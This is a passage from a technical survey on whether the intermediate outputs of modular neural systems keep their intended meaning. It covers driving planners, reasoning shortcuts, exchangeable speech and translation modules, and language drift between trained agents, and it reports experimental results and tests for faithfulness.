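| Motion module: boxes | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
| Motion module: queries | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Mapping module: displayed map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Mapping module: queries | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy module: displayed map | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Occupancy module: queries | 0.38% | 0.78 m |

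The planner does far better with boxes alone than with no input, but it does better still with queries in every case. Some of the gap may exist because networks learn more easily from vectors than from boxes. That probably can't explain the mapping result. A map of lanes doesn't show traffic, yet a planner with only the mapping module's queries hit other road users almost as rarely as one with the full grid. The queries presumably contain something that the displayed map doesn't, and the car's own speed is a likely candidate given how well AD-MLP did.

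The final system, PARA-Drive, trains all the tasks side by side on the same grid. Its planner receives the grid, the route command and sometimes the car's motion, but nothing from the other modules. Operators can therefore switch those modules off while the car is driving, which makes the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. When the modules are on, their outputs are about as good as UniAD's. With the same image network, PARA-Drive scored 0.37 on object detection, against 0.38 for UniAD, and PARA-Drive's road maps were slightly better.

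In PARA-Drive, moving a displayed box by hand would not change the plan, because no connection leads from the box to the planner. Changing an intermediate output by hand would also have had no effect on the final output of Koh and colleagues' bird network with parallel branches.

### Useful in training, unused on the road

It would be easy to conclude that the extra tasks are unnecessary, but leaving them out of training made the planner worse. The planner in this comparison always received the grid and never the other modules' outputs:

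| Task left out of training | Collisions | Distance from human path | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Mapping | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Occupancy | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Motion forecasting | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

The tasks help because their losses force the grid to contain information about lanes and road users, which the planner can use. Without mapping, the usual two scores improved slightly, but the car left its lane more than twice as often.

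The tasks don't have to produce outputs that people can read in detail. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, a system that uses no human-labelled boxes or maps of driving scenes. UAD divides the view from above into sectors, like slices of a pie, and learns to predict whether each sector contains an object, using labels from an existing image detector. It also learns to predict how the sectors will change over the next few moments.

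This simpler task was enough for good planning. UAD's collision rate on nuScenes was 38.7% lower than UniAD's, and in one closed-loop test it scored 41 points higher than VAD, another modular system. The change of task may not account for the whole improvement, because UAD's planner was also trained on rotated copies of each scene. An engineer inspecting UAD would learn that something is to the left, but not whether it is a cyclist or a van.

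Driving can also improve while the displayed outputs become less accurate. *DriveMamba* (2026) found that enlarging one part of its network improved planning the most but slightly reduced perception accuracy, perhaps because the network mainly processed information that mattered for the plan.

Huang and colleagues use displayed outputs more directly as a training signal. Human drivers drift within their lanes for reasons the cameras can't show, so during training the system replaces each point on the human's path with a nearby point on a lane centre it has detected, if one is close enough. It also penalises paths that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. The system completed 48.6% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and did much better than the same network trained only to imitate people. This training ties the plan more closely to the displayed lanes,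 although a plan can follow a displayed lane without being computed from it. It also means that when the system detects a lane wrongly, the planner is trained to follow the wrong path.

### What happens when the car follows its plan

PARA-Drive's experiments were all open-loop, and *DriveTransformer* (2025) argues that such tests can't measure real planning ability. In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD in closed-loop simulation with modules removed. Their simulator also delayed the car's actions by the system's computing time, so slow systems reacted late.

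Removing the motion forecaster from UniAD clearly made it drive worse, and in most cases removing either the map or the motion module cut VAD's driving score by more than a third. Ji and colleagues see this as a conflict with PARA-Drive's open-loop results, but the two experiments removed different things. PARA-Drive cut a link, which leaves the forecasting task in place during training, so the grid still learns about motion. Removing the module takes away both the task and the module's queries. When Weng and colleagues left motion forecasting out of training, their planner also got much worse. Neither this result nor Ji and colleagues' shows that the planner depends on the displayed forecasts.

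Removing the occupancy module, by contrast, raised UniAD's driving score by about 17%. It was the one module whose displayed output directly altered the plan, through the adjustment that Weng and colleagues had already found harmful. The adjustment runs only when there seems to be an obstacle ahead, and it can take more than 150 milliseconds, so it delayed the car's reaction when the car most needed to react quickly.

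Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, asked whether a planner can have too much information. They built on PARA-Drive's design and gave the planner less and less of the grid. First they hid the strips furthest to the left and right, then they merged square patches of cells into single vectors. They tested each version on Bench2Drive's 220 short routes:

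| Vectors the planner receives | Routes completed | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (whole grid) | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 (sides hidden only when driving) | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 (sides hidden in training too) | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

The success rate was 21 percentage points higher with the 375-vector version than with the whole grid, while the open-loop error was almost the same. The researchers had frozen the network that produces the grid before training the planner, so better perception is unlikely to explain the improvement.

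They suggest that a planner given the whole grid memorises landmarks that happened to accompany certain actions in training. The weights it placed on the grid cells had sharp peaks in distant places that were often hidden from view or irrelevant. Such weights are only indirect evidence of what a network uses. The second row of the table is more direct evidence, because it uses the same trained planner as the first row, and the car still drove better without the sides of the grid. The improvement is about 11 routes out of 220, though, so some of it could be chance.

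The 375 vectors in the planner's narrower input are just as unlabelled as the original 10,000, and the displayed boxes still aren't among them. Holtz and colleagues removed some of the irrelevant information that a planner can pick up through a bypass, but they didn't make the planner rely on outputs that people can read.

### Debugging and safety checks

If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the display, as with separately trained modules. If it was, the fault is probably in the planner. If it wasn't, the grid may have lacked the information, or the decoder may have failed to extract it. But the display doesn't explain why the car acted, since the car may brake for something else even when a pedestrian is displayed.

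This is a different problem from the shortcut that reports pedestrians as red lights, because here every label can be right.

*MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of several modules in an existing driving system made its planning only slightly worse, and suggests that the planner may have been failing to make good use of those outputs. If so, a better planner might still benefit from them.

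Displayed outputs can also be used to check a finished plan. A separate program can reject the planned path if it overlaps with the predicted positions of other road users. The system in *SparseDrive* (2024) lowers the scores of candidate paths that would lead to a collision and then chooses among the rest. This reduced the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08% with almost no increase in distance from the human path. The paper reports that changing the path after planning, as UniAD does, greatly increased that distance.

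With a check like this, the displayed outputs affect the car's behaviour whatever the planner learned. But the check isn't independent if its boxes come from the same grid as the plan. A pedestrian missing from the grid would be missing from both the boxes and the planner's input, so a dangerous path would pass the check. A detector with its own network, and preferably its own sensor, would be less likely to make the same mistake.

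### Erasing one car at a time

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what SparseDrive's planner depends on. For each detected road user, they set its vector to zero, ran the planner again and measured how much the plan changed. They also used a rule based on position, speed and type of object to judge whether that road user could physically affect the car.

Across 81 moments from nuScenes, erasing a relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and erasing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. This is good evidence that the planner uses information about particular road users, and mostly the relevant ones. But erasing the most influential irrelevant road user at each moment changed the plan by 4.8% on average. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes relies as heavily on an irrelevant road user as on a relevant one.

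This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the largest of many values against an average. About 50 road users were detected at each moment, most of them irrelevant, so even with a slightly noisy planner the largest effect among them would be well above their average. The rule can also be wrong. It gives a score near zero to anything standing still outside the car's path, including a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, for whom a careful driver might well slow down.

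Guo and colleagues then erased the road users that had a large effect but seemed irrelevant. The average distance from the human path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change as a sign that the open-loop score doesn't reflect what the planner relies on. The increase may also mean that some erased vectors contained useful information.

Erasing a vector removes everything in it, including information that the box doesn't show. Testing whether the planner depends on the box itself would take two steps. In the notation used earlier, an engineer would first change $q$ so that the displayed box $Bq$ moves into the car's lane, with as little other change as possible, and the plan should change. The engineer would then change $q$ in directions that leave $Bq$ the same, and the plan should hardly change. A planner that passes only the first step uses the displayed information but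 also uses information that bypasses the box.

Giving the planner only the boxes is the surest way to pass both parts. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, a planner given only the boxes deviated about twice as far from the human path as one given the queries, and its collision rate was about seven times as high.

### Reasons written in words

Some newer systems describe the scene and explain their decisions in ordinary language. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one of them, DriveVLM. Its high-level planning is done by a slow model that handles images and text, while a fast policy controls the car in real time. The text may correctly explain the high-level plan while the fast policy brakes for something that is not in the text.

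A single model that writes the reason before the path can usually still use the images when it produces the path. If designers train it to match human explanations and human paths with separate losses, the explanation, much like UniAD's boxes, can be correct even if the model doesn't use it to produce the path.

Checking whether the reason and the path agree is useful, but agreement doesn't prove that one led to the other. A model could write "slowing for a pedestrian" and plan to slow down because it worked out both from the same image. To find out, one would have to change the sentence to "the road is clear", keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes. In a safe car, perhaps it shouldn't change much, since a wrong sentence could cause an accident if the path depended on it. In 2026, Guan and colleagues still listed the link between language and action as an open problem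 in the field.

Outsiders can run such tests only on systems they have access to. According to Lan and Hao, neither Tesla nor Momenta, two self-driving car developers, had published official research documents on its planner by the time of their review. They had to infer the designs from talks and videos. These can show what a system displays, but not whether its planner uses the displayed information.

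## Testing modules and training them to keep their meaning

Anyone with full access to a system can test its intermediate outputs in several ways, and each test misses faults that another finds. Most of the tests need a trained system, but counting the shortcuts a task allows needs only a description of the task. The count also shows what a remedy has to change.

### Comparing outputs with human labels

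The most direct test is to have people write down the correct intermediate outputs for inputs that the system didn't see in training, then compare them with the system's own outputs case by case. In their overview of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues recommend a confusion matrix, a table of how often the system reported each combination of concepts for each true combination.

The matrix shows what kind of error a module makes. In the XOR task, where the answer is 1 if two bits differ, shortcut A always output 0 for the first bit and put the answer in the second. Shortcut B flipped both bits. The two errors differ in collapse, which is $1 - p/m$, where $m$ is the number of true combinations and $p$ is the number of combinations the module outputs. Shortcut A outputs only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. Shortcut B outputs all four, so its collapse is 0 even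 though every bit is wrong.

Some researchers train without concept labels and work out afterwards what each output means. Renaming 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 would make every output of shortcut B correct, but renaming can't fix shortcut A, because its outputs don't distinguish between some inputs.

A module that passes this test matches its labels on the kinds of cases tested, though its outputs may still leak or have no effect on the later module.

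Without concept labels, one can train the system several times and compare the resulting concept modules. Disagreement shows that the task does not fully determine the concepts. Agreement is less conclusive, because every run may have learned the same shortcut instead of the intended concepts.

### Changing an output by hand

Before an intervention, the tester should decide what effect it ought to have. For example, the plan should change if the tester deletes a pedestrian in the car's path, but not if the pedestrian is far behind the car.

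One useful test is to replace intermediate outputs with their true values. If the final answer then gets worse, as it did in Parisini and colleagues' system for simple 3D shapes, the later module was relying on something other than the outputs' meaning.

Passing the test shows that the later module responds correctly to the intermediate output, but not that the earlier module produces that output correctly. When the later module is a set of fixed rules, as in the XOR task, the test always succeeds, whatever shortcut the concept module has learned. A failure can also be misleading. If a network's scores never rise above 0.95, the classifier was not trained on a score of exactly 1 and may respond oddly to it for that reason alone.

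### Swapping values between two inputs

One can avoid such artificial values by taking them from another run. Researchers who work on causal abstraction, the study of whether a network's internal steps correspond to those of a simpler, readable program, call this an interchange intervention. The tester runs the system on two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and then finishes the run on $x$ with one intermediate output taken from the run on $x'$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the intermediate outputs, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the true concepts, $h$ the later module and $\beta^*$ the correct rule, the system passes when

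$$h\big(z_1(x'),\, z_2(x)\big) = \beta^*\big(c_1(x'),\, c_2(x)\big).$$

Suppose $x$ shows the bits 0, 1 and $x'$ shows 1, 1. Replacing the first bit of $x$ with that of $x'$ gives 1, 1, so the answer should change from 1 to 0.

| Concept module | Report on $x$ | Report on $x'$ | After the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
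| Shortcut B | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The test catches shortcut A because the first output doesn't affect its answers. Shortcut B passes this swap and every other one, since flipping both bits never changes the XOR. Passing therefore shows that each output has the right role in the calculation, but not that an output of 1 represents a true value of 1. Checking that still requires comparing the outputs with labels.

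Swapping also exposes leakage. The crow and the grackle in the earlier example both have black wings, so exchanging their wing scores should change nothing, but it makes the system classify the crow as a grackle.

### Exchanging whole modules

Another test is to train two copies of a system from different random starting points and connect the first module of one to the second module of the other, without further training. If the modules pass information only through the intended meaning of the intermediate output, the mixed system should work about as well as the originals.

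In *Enforcing Encoder-Decoder Modularity in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Dalmia, Mohamed and colleagues tried this on speech recognition. An encoder turned recorded telephone calls into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder turned the vectors into text. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words for every 100 words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the system writes many extra words.

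| What the encoder passes on | Errors with original encoder | Errors after exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 8.5%, 8.5% | 569%, 597% |
| Vectors, with labels on a side branch | 7.8%, 7.9% | 851%, 747% |
| Probabilities of word pieces | 8.7%, 8.8% | 9.0%, 8.6% |
| Ranked list of likely word pieces | 8.4%, 8.6% | 8.6%, 8.5% |
| Logarithms of the probabilities | 8.0%, 8.0% | 61%, 55% |

The two encoders in the top row differed only in their random starting point, but neither worked at all with the other's decoder. This can happen because, when both modules learn, the overall loss leaves them free to change the code they share.

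The next version added a layer that predicted word pieces from the encoder's vectors, and a loss that penalised its mistakes. This improved the original systems but didn't make the encoders interchangeable, because the decoder still took the vectors as input, not the word pieces. The boxes on a self-driving car's display have the same weakness, because later modules don't take them as input either.

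To make the modules interchangeable, the researchers had the encoder pass on only the probabilities of named word pieces, or a ranked list of the most likely ones. They also trained these outputs on the correct text, using a loss that doesn't require the timing of each piece in the recording. Systems with exchanged modules then made about as many errors as the originals.

In *LegoNN*, Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) extended the method to translation. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches that of human translators. An English-to-German system scored 29.2 with its own encoder and 28.7 when another was swapped in. When they removed the loss on the encoder's output, the system still scored 29.2 with its own encoder but 0.0 with the swapped-in one. The encoder passed on probabilities over a fixed list of word pieces with or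 without this loss, so the right format isn't enough to give an output the right meaning.

They also swapped modules with different internal designs, which barely changed performance, and connected decoders to encoders that had been trained entirely separately. Connecting separately trained modules was hardest for translation, and versions that passed on a ranked list worked better than those that passed on probabilities.

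Exchangeable modules are useful for building new systems. A decoder from a German-to-English translator, connected to a Romanian encoder, scored 35.0 without further training, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary system trained on Romanian. A German-to-English decoder connected to an encoder for European Parliament speeches matched an ordinary speech recogniser's error rate of 18.4%. A third combination used a phoneme recogniser trained on the speeches, a pronunciation module trained on TED talks and a decoder from the translator, and had an error rate of 19.0%.

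Exchangeable systems performed almost as well as ordinary ones in these tests. The best exchangeable system for English-to-German translation scored 27.5 across several test sets, 0.8 below an ordinary system, and there was no clear loss on speech recognition.

A pass doesn't prove that the shared meaning is the intended one, though. Two encoders trained on the same faulty labels will make the same mistakes, and a decoder that has learned to correct for one encoder's mistakes will also work with the other. An encoder that fails may still carry the right information in a different code.

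The test is also weak when the later module follows fixed rules, because any concept module that gives perfect answers will work with those rules. In the XOR task, it would help to read one bit with one system and the other bit with another, provided each system reads its bits separately. If one system flips its bits and the other doesn't, every answer is wrong.

### Counting shortcuts before training

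Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes impossible, because the formula requires checking every map from true concepts to reported ones. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts there are $2^k$ combinations and $(2^k)^{2^k}$ possible maps between them, or about 17 million for three concepts and $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for four.

Marconato and colleagues describe a program called countrss that writes the conditions as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has, with a known probability that the estimate is close to the true number. To keep the formula manageable, the program assumes that the concept module processes each object separately. A newer method, published by Takemura and colleagues in 2026, checks only whether the rules and data leave exactly one possible mapping.

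If the count is zero, perfect training leads to the correct concepts, under the conditions of the theorem described earlier. A high count signals a risk, but it doesn't show which mapping the module will learn. A module that starts from good pretraining may well end up with the right one.

The count depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the losses, and the mappings the module can learn. A remedy has to change at least one of these.

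### How many labels are enough?

Labels for intermediate outputs are the most obvious remedy, and they also raised the faithfulness of neural module networks. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, worked out how many are necessary when the concept module can learn any mapping. Let $n_y$ be the number of concept combinations that lead to the answer $y$, and let $\nu_y$ be the number of those that people have labelled. The mappings that fit all the answers and labels number

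$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y - \nu_y}.$$

Each unlabelled combination can go to any of the $n_y$ combinations with the same answer, while each labelled one has only one place to go. If the system must also be able to reconstruct its input from the concepts, no two combinations can share a report, and the number falls to

$$\prod_y (n_y - \nu_y)!$$

Their example has three bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Four combinations lead to each answer. With the labels divided equally between odd and even, the formulas give:

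| Labelled combinations out of 8 | Mappings that fit | Mappings that also allow reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers include the correct mapping. A few labels remove most of the shortcuts, but removing all of them requires labeling six of the eight combinations if reconstruction is used, and all eight if it isn't. When the researchers trained a network on this task without labels, it learned wrong concepts both with and without reconstruction.

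The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so 20 concepts have more than a million, which is too many to label by hand. A large pretrained model can provide cheaper labels, but such models make mistakes even on basic concepts.

Another method needs only a few labelled examples of each concept. It averages the network's internal vectors for those examples to form a prototype, then assigns each new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. If the concepts form separate clusters, this can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling. The method is less suitable for concepts without a typical appearance.

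### Sharing a module between tasks

Labels for final answers can also settle what a concept means if several tasks use the same concept module. In the earlier example, where a 4 and a 5 sum to 9 and a 3 and a 2 sum to 5, 60 readings fit the data. The number falls when the system also has to answer other questions about the same images:

| Answers the system must give | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
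| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

A module can get both the sum and the product of two digits right while swapping the digits. If it reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, it still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and it can swap 3 and 2 in the same way. This contradicts Marconato and colleagues' statement that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading. Also asking which digit is larger rules out these swaps.

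A second task helps only if it distinguishes things that the first task treats the same. A parking task in which the car must also stop for both pedestrians and red lights would add no information for telling the two apart. An ambulance task would add some information, because an ambulance may cross a red light, but not when there is a pedestrian. Someone also has to supply correct answers for every added task.

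Designers can sometimes add a rule instead, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A module that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears with a green light. This works only if the training data includes such scenes. A task like addition has no sensible rule to add.

### Reconstructing the input

Reconstruction needs no labels. Another network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the reported concepts, and a loss penalises differences from the original. If the concept module reports 4 for both 2 and 5, the decoder has no information about which digit to draw. But reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gives every digit its own code, so the decoder can learn to draw a 3 when it receives a 1.

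The method suits handwritten digits better than street scenes. To redraw a pedestrian from the word "pedestrian", the system has to separate the person from the background, which may require hand-drawn boxes or outlines. Reconstruction also rewards a concept module for packing as much of the image as possible into its outputs, which could encourage leakage if those outputs are graded scores.

Contrastive learning is easier to train than reconstruction. It rewards a module for producing the same concepts for two slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts for different images. Both methods discourage the module from merging concepts, but neither determines which name each concept gets. In contrastive learning, the alterations must also preserve the image's meaning, and rotating a digit too far might change it.

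Some methods only spread the module's probability over more concepts. One rewards using all concepts across a batch of images, and another prevents very confident predictions. A module that splits its probability equally between "pedestrian" and "red light" can satisfy the second method and still stop the car every time.

### Processing each object separately

If a module receives only one object as input, its output can't depend on other objects. In the three-bit task, suppose a separate module reads each bit. Each module can keep its bit or flip it, and the answer stays right as long as an even number of modules flip. That leaves four possible mappings instead of 65,536, and a single example with all three bits labelled rules out the three wrong ones.

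If the same module reads all three bits, only the correct mapping is left, even without labels, because flipping all three bits would turn odd parity into even.

There is a general condition for a shared module that reads $k$ objects separately. The rule has to give different answers for $k$ copies of one value and $k$ copies of another. Addition meets it, because two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8. XOR doesn't, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. When the condition holds, Marconato and colleagues report a bound on the share of wrong concepts,

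$$\text{concept error} \le \text{constant} \times (\text{answer error})^{1/k},$$

as the answer error approaches zero. Some rules may forgive a misreading of one object but not the same misreading of all $k$. A module that misreads one object in ten then makes that mistake on both objects only about once in a hundred pairs. With two objects, an answer error of 1% could therefore hide a concept error of around 10%.

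Designers can use a pretrained detector to separate the objects in a camera image, but the detector's mistakes then enter the system. Processing each object separately also leaves confusions within a single object, and it failed to remove all the shortcuts on one benchmark with geometric figures.

Researchers had tested four of the ten kinds of remedy in the overview, including concept labels and prototypes, on a set of realistic dashcam images. None of the four removed all the shortcuts.

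### Narrowing what a module can pass on

The remedies so far are mainly for intermediate outputs that have the wrong meaning. When an output carries extra information, it helps to limit how much it can carry. Rounding concepts to yes or no is the extreme case, but a milder limit can be enough, as it was in the speech recognisers.

Their encoder could pass on either probabilities or their logarithms. In theory these contain the same information, but they differ in how easily a decoder can use it. Suppose two unlikely word pieces have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. The difference is only 0.0009, which has little effect on a decoder that is also processing much larger numbers. The natural logarithms are about $-6.9$ and $-9.2$, which are easy to tell apart. The decoder can then learn the pattern in the values one encoder gives to unlikely word pieces when it makes a particular mistake. Dalmia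 and colleagues use this to explain the last row of the exchange table, where the error rate with logarithms fell to 8.0% before an exchange but rose to between 55% and 61% after one.

A ranked list can carry a lot of information. With 100 word pieces, an ordered list of 20 could carry up to about 130 bits at each moment. The ranked list probably works because training doesn't push the encoder to use that capacity for anything else. A slight change to a weight usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so no gradient passes from the decoder to the encoder.

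### Stopping the gradient between modules

Designers can also block the gradient and train each module on its own loss. This would have prevented the drift in the earlier system with two weights, where joint training moved the first weight from the correct value of 1 to about 2.45. If the gradient from the final result stops at the second module, the first weight stays at 1 and the second rises to 6. The final result is just as good, and the intermediate output is still the distance.

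In this example, the first module already passes on everything the second one needs. But a module trained on its own loss may discard something useful. Training an encoder to identify word pieces does little to preserve the speaker's tone of voice, which can show whether a remark is a question.

The results from Dalmia and colleagues suggest that the loss in accuracy depends on the task. On telephone calls, the ranked-list system, in which no gradient reached the encoder from the decoder, had a word error rate of 8.5%, the same as the ordinary system. The version that let the gradient through had 8.4%. For translation, the ranked-list system scored 26.9, compared with 27.5 for the version with the gradient and 28.3 for the ordinary system. Recognising word pieces is a large part of transcribing speech, but the encoder translated poorly by itself, scoring only 18.5.

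The cost was higher when the researchers behind the 2019 speech study trained an encoder first, froze it, and then trained a new decoder on its outputs:

| What the decoder receives | Errors, trained at the same time | Errors, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of 10 | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Ranked list of 50 | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Probabilities, one moment at a time | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Probabilities, five moments at a time | 8.4% | 12.2% |

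Dalmia and colleagues think the losses with ranked lists occurred because the decoder's inputs varied too little during training. A missing gradient can't explain these losses, because no gradient passed through the lists in either case. The team had distorted the recordings during training to make the system more robust, but a finished encoder has learned to ignore such distortions, so its outputs hardly vary. They suggest distorting the encoder's outputs directly as well.

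The table lists two partial remedies: passing on ranks instead of exact probabilities, and letting the decoder process several moments together. Another is to connect the modules and briefly train the whole system. In the *LegoNN* experiments, this lowered the error rate on parliamentary speeches from 18.4% to 16.1% with two modules and from 19.0% to 14.8% with three. But training on the final result can change the earlier modules again, so designers who want to keep the modules exchangeable should repeat the exchange test afterwards.

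### A transcript in the middle

A readable intermediate stage can also make a system more accurate. In *Searchable Hidden Intermediates for End-to-End Models of Decomposable Sequence Tasks* (2021), Dalmia, Yan and colleagues built a system that translates Spanish telephone calls into English. They trained it end to end with losses on both the Spanish transcript and the English translation.

The system first writes the transcript one word piece at a time, producing a vector at each step. Because an early mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence, it uses beam search, which keeps the 16 most promising partial transcripts, extends each one, and drops the weakest. When the best transcript is complete, the translation module receives that transcript's vectors. An ordinary end-to-end system has no intermediate transcript to search over.

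| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Separate recogniser and translator | 50.7 |
| Ordinary end-to-end system | 49.5 |
| With searchable transcript | 52.6 |
| With another model helping to choose the transcript | 53.7 |
| With direct access to the speech as well | 55.0 |

The ordinary end-to-end system also learned from transcripts, though only through a side branch, so the gain doesn't come from additional labels. The new system was slightly larger, with 40.5 million weights instead of 37.9 million, which may account for a little of the difference. But searching harder for a good transcript also improved the translation, which suggests that the search itself helped.

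The transcript also makes the system easier to test and repair. On a separate set of calls, about 23% of the transcribed words were wrong and the translation scored 52.7. When the researchers supplied the correct transcript, the score rose to 64.9, so better transcription would improve the system a good deal. They also tested the system on recordings of people reading aloud, which differed greatly from its training data. Adding a language model suited to the new recordings, without retraining anything else, cut the transcript's error rate from 46.8% to 36.7% and raised the translation score from 11.8 to 14.4.

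The translation module receives the vectors rather than the readable transcript. The system computes them from both the speech and the words written so far, so they could also carry a speaker's hesitation or an alternative guess at an unclear word. This complicates the test with correct transcripts, which replaces the words but leaves the information from the speech in the vectors.

In the most accurate version, the translation module also receives the speech directly, which lets information bypass the transcript. This helps when the transcript is poor. On sentences with 40% to 80% of the words transcribed wrongly, the version without the bypass did worse than the ordinary system, and adding the bypass removed that disadvantage. As in driving, designers who want the best result have a reason to give the later module information that doesn't pass through the readable stage. Here, though, the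 version without the bypass already did better overall than the ordinary system.

### When the ambiguity can't be removed

Sometimes several meanings still fit the data after designers have used all the labels, tasks and rules available to them. It would then help if the system were uncertain about the ambiguous concepts and confident about the rest. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems tend to be very confident about both.

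Marconato and colleagues' method, bears, trains several concept modules, usually 5 to 10, with the same rules. Each has to give correct final answers, and an added loss pushes them to use different concepts. The system then averages their predictions. One module might report pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite, so the average is uncertain about both. If only one meaning of "green light" fits the data, the modules' predictions for it match and the average stays confident.

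The average has to assign a probability to each combination of concepts rather than to each concept separately. In the XOR task, suppose an image shows 1, 0, but some modules label it 1, 0 and others 0, 1. Giving each combination a probability of 0.5 is fine, because both lead to the right answer. But a system that stores a separate probability for each bit records 0.5 for both. Treating the bits as independent, it then gives 0, 0 and 1, 1 a probability of 0.25 each, and both lead to the wrong answer. A newer method avoids this with a single model that starts with every concept blank and fills them in over several steps, so later choices can depend on earlier ones.

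These methods don't remove any shortcuts, and modules that agree can all be wrong. But the uncertainty the methods report shows where labels would help most. When the only concepts are pedestrians and red lights, 27 mappings keep the car's behaviour correct. An ideal ensemble that weighted them equally would report a 2/3 probability of a pedestrian every time the car had to stop, whether or not there was one. An ambulance using those concepts would wait at red lights even in an emergency, which is unhelpful but much safer than confidently driving on. In theory, labels for only three situations would resolve the ambiguity: a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, and both together.

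## Messages in text and in vectors

The Spanish transcript inside the speech translator kept close to its intended meaning partly because one of the training losses compared it with correct transcripts. Agents built from language models usually have no such labels for the messages they exchange. Experiments on language drift, the departure of messages from ordinary usage during training, show that a word like "child" or "red" may not keep its meaning when training rewards only the final result, even though the agents start from human language.

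### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected two small translation networks. The English writer received a French sentence and wrote an English message, and the German writer turned that message into German. Both had already learned their half of the job, mostly from TED talks. The researchers then trained them together on photo captions, using only the French and German versions. The German writer learned to produce the correct German caption, and the English writer received the reward

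$$R = \log p_B(\text{German caption} \mid \text{English message}),$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the German writer gives to the correct caption. The English captions played no part in this reward, so they could serve to measure drift. The BLEU scores were:

| Training on the captions | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German writer only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
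| Both writers, reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, with rewards for likely English and for matching the photo | 26.2 | 27.9 |

With the reward alone, the German improved by 8 points and the English fell by 15. The drift brought little benefit, since training only the German writer already gave about 6 of those 8 points, and the two versions with extra rewards did better in both languages. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards help by narrowing the range of codes the two networks can settle on.

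Some drifted messages were broken English, such as "a old teaching black watching on the table table", which the German writer still translated with the correct word for "man". In one run, the English writer used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 sentences, and the German writer could translate "punk" as "Kind" (child), although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

### Form, meaning and fit to one partner

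Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) divided drift into three kinds in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. In their game, a speaker sees two clip-art pictures of the characters Mike and Jenny and describes one picture. A listener then has to pick the right picture from the description.

- Structural drift affects grammar and fluency, as in "it is camping camping camping". An ordinary language model can detect it by giving the message a low probability.
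- Semantic drift makes a message false of the picture if its words have their usual meanings, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. A language model that also sees the picture can detect this.
- Pragmatic drift affects what the listener takes from the message. The sentence can be fluent and true, but the trained listener gets more from it than a person would. The sign of it is a listener that does better than people do.

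The results with people show how misleading the trained listener's score can be:

| Speaker | Correct picks by its own listener | Correct picks by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the reward | 98% | 50% |
| Image captioner without reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner fine-tuned on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a penalty for leaving the original captioner | 79% | 69% |
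| Frozen captioner with a trained chooser | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained from scratch scored highest with its own listener, but people who read its messages did no better than chance. Fine-tuning a captioner on the reward also made its captions less useful to people.

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was good English and true. When training changed only the part that chose a caption, the trained listener picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also changed the vision networks of both speaker and listener, the listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

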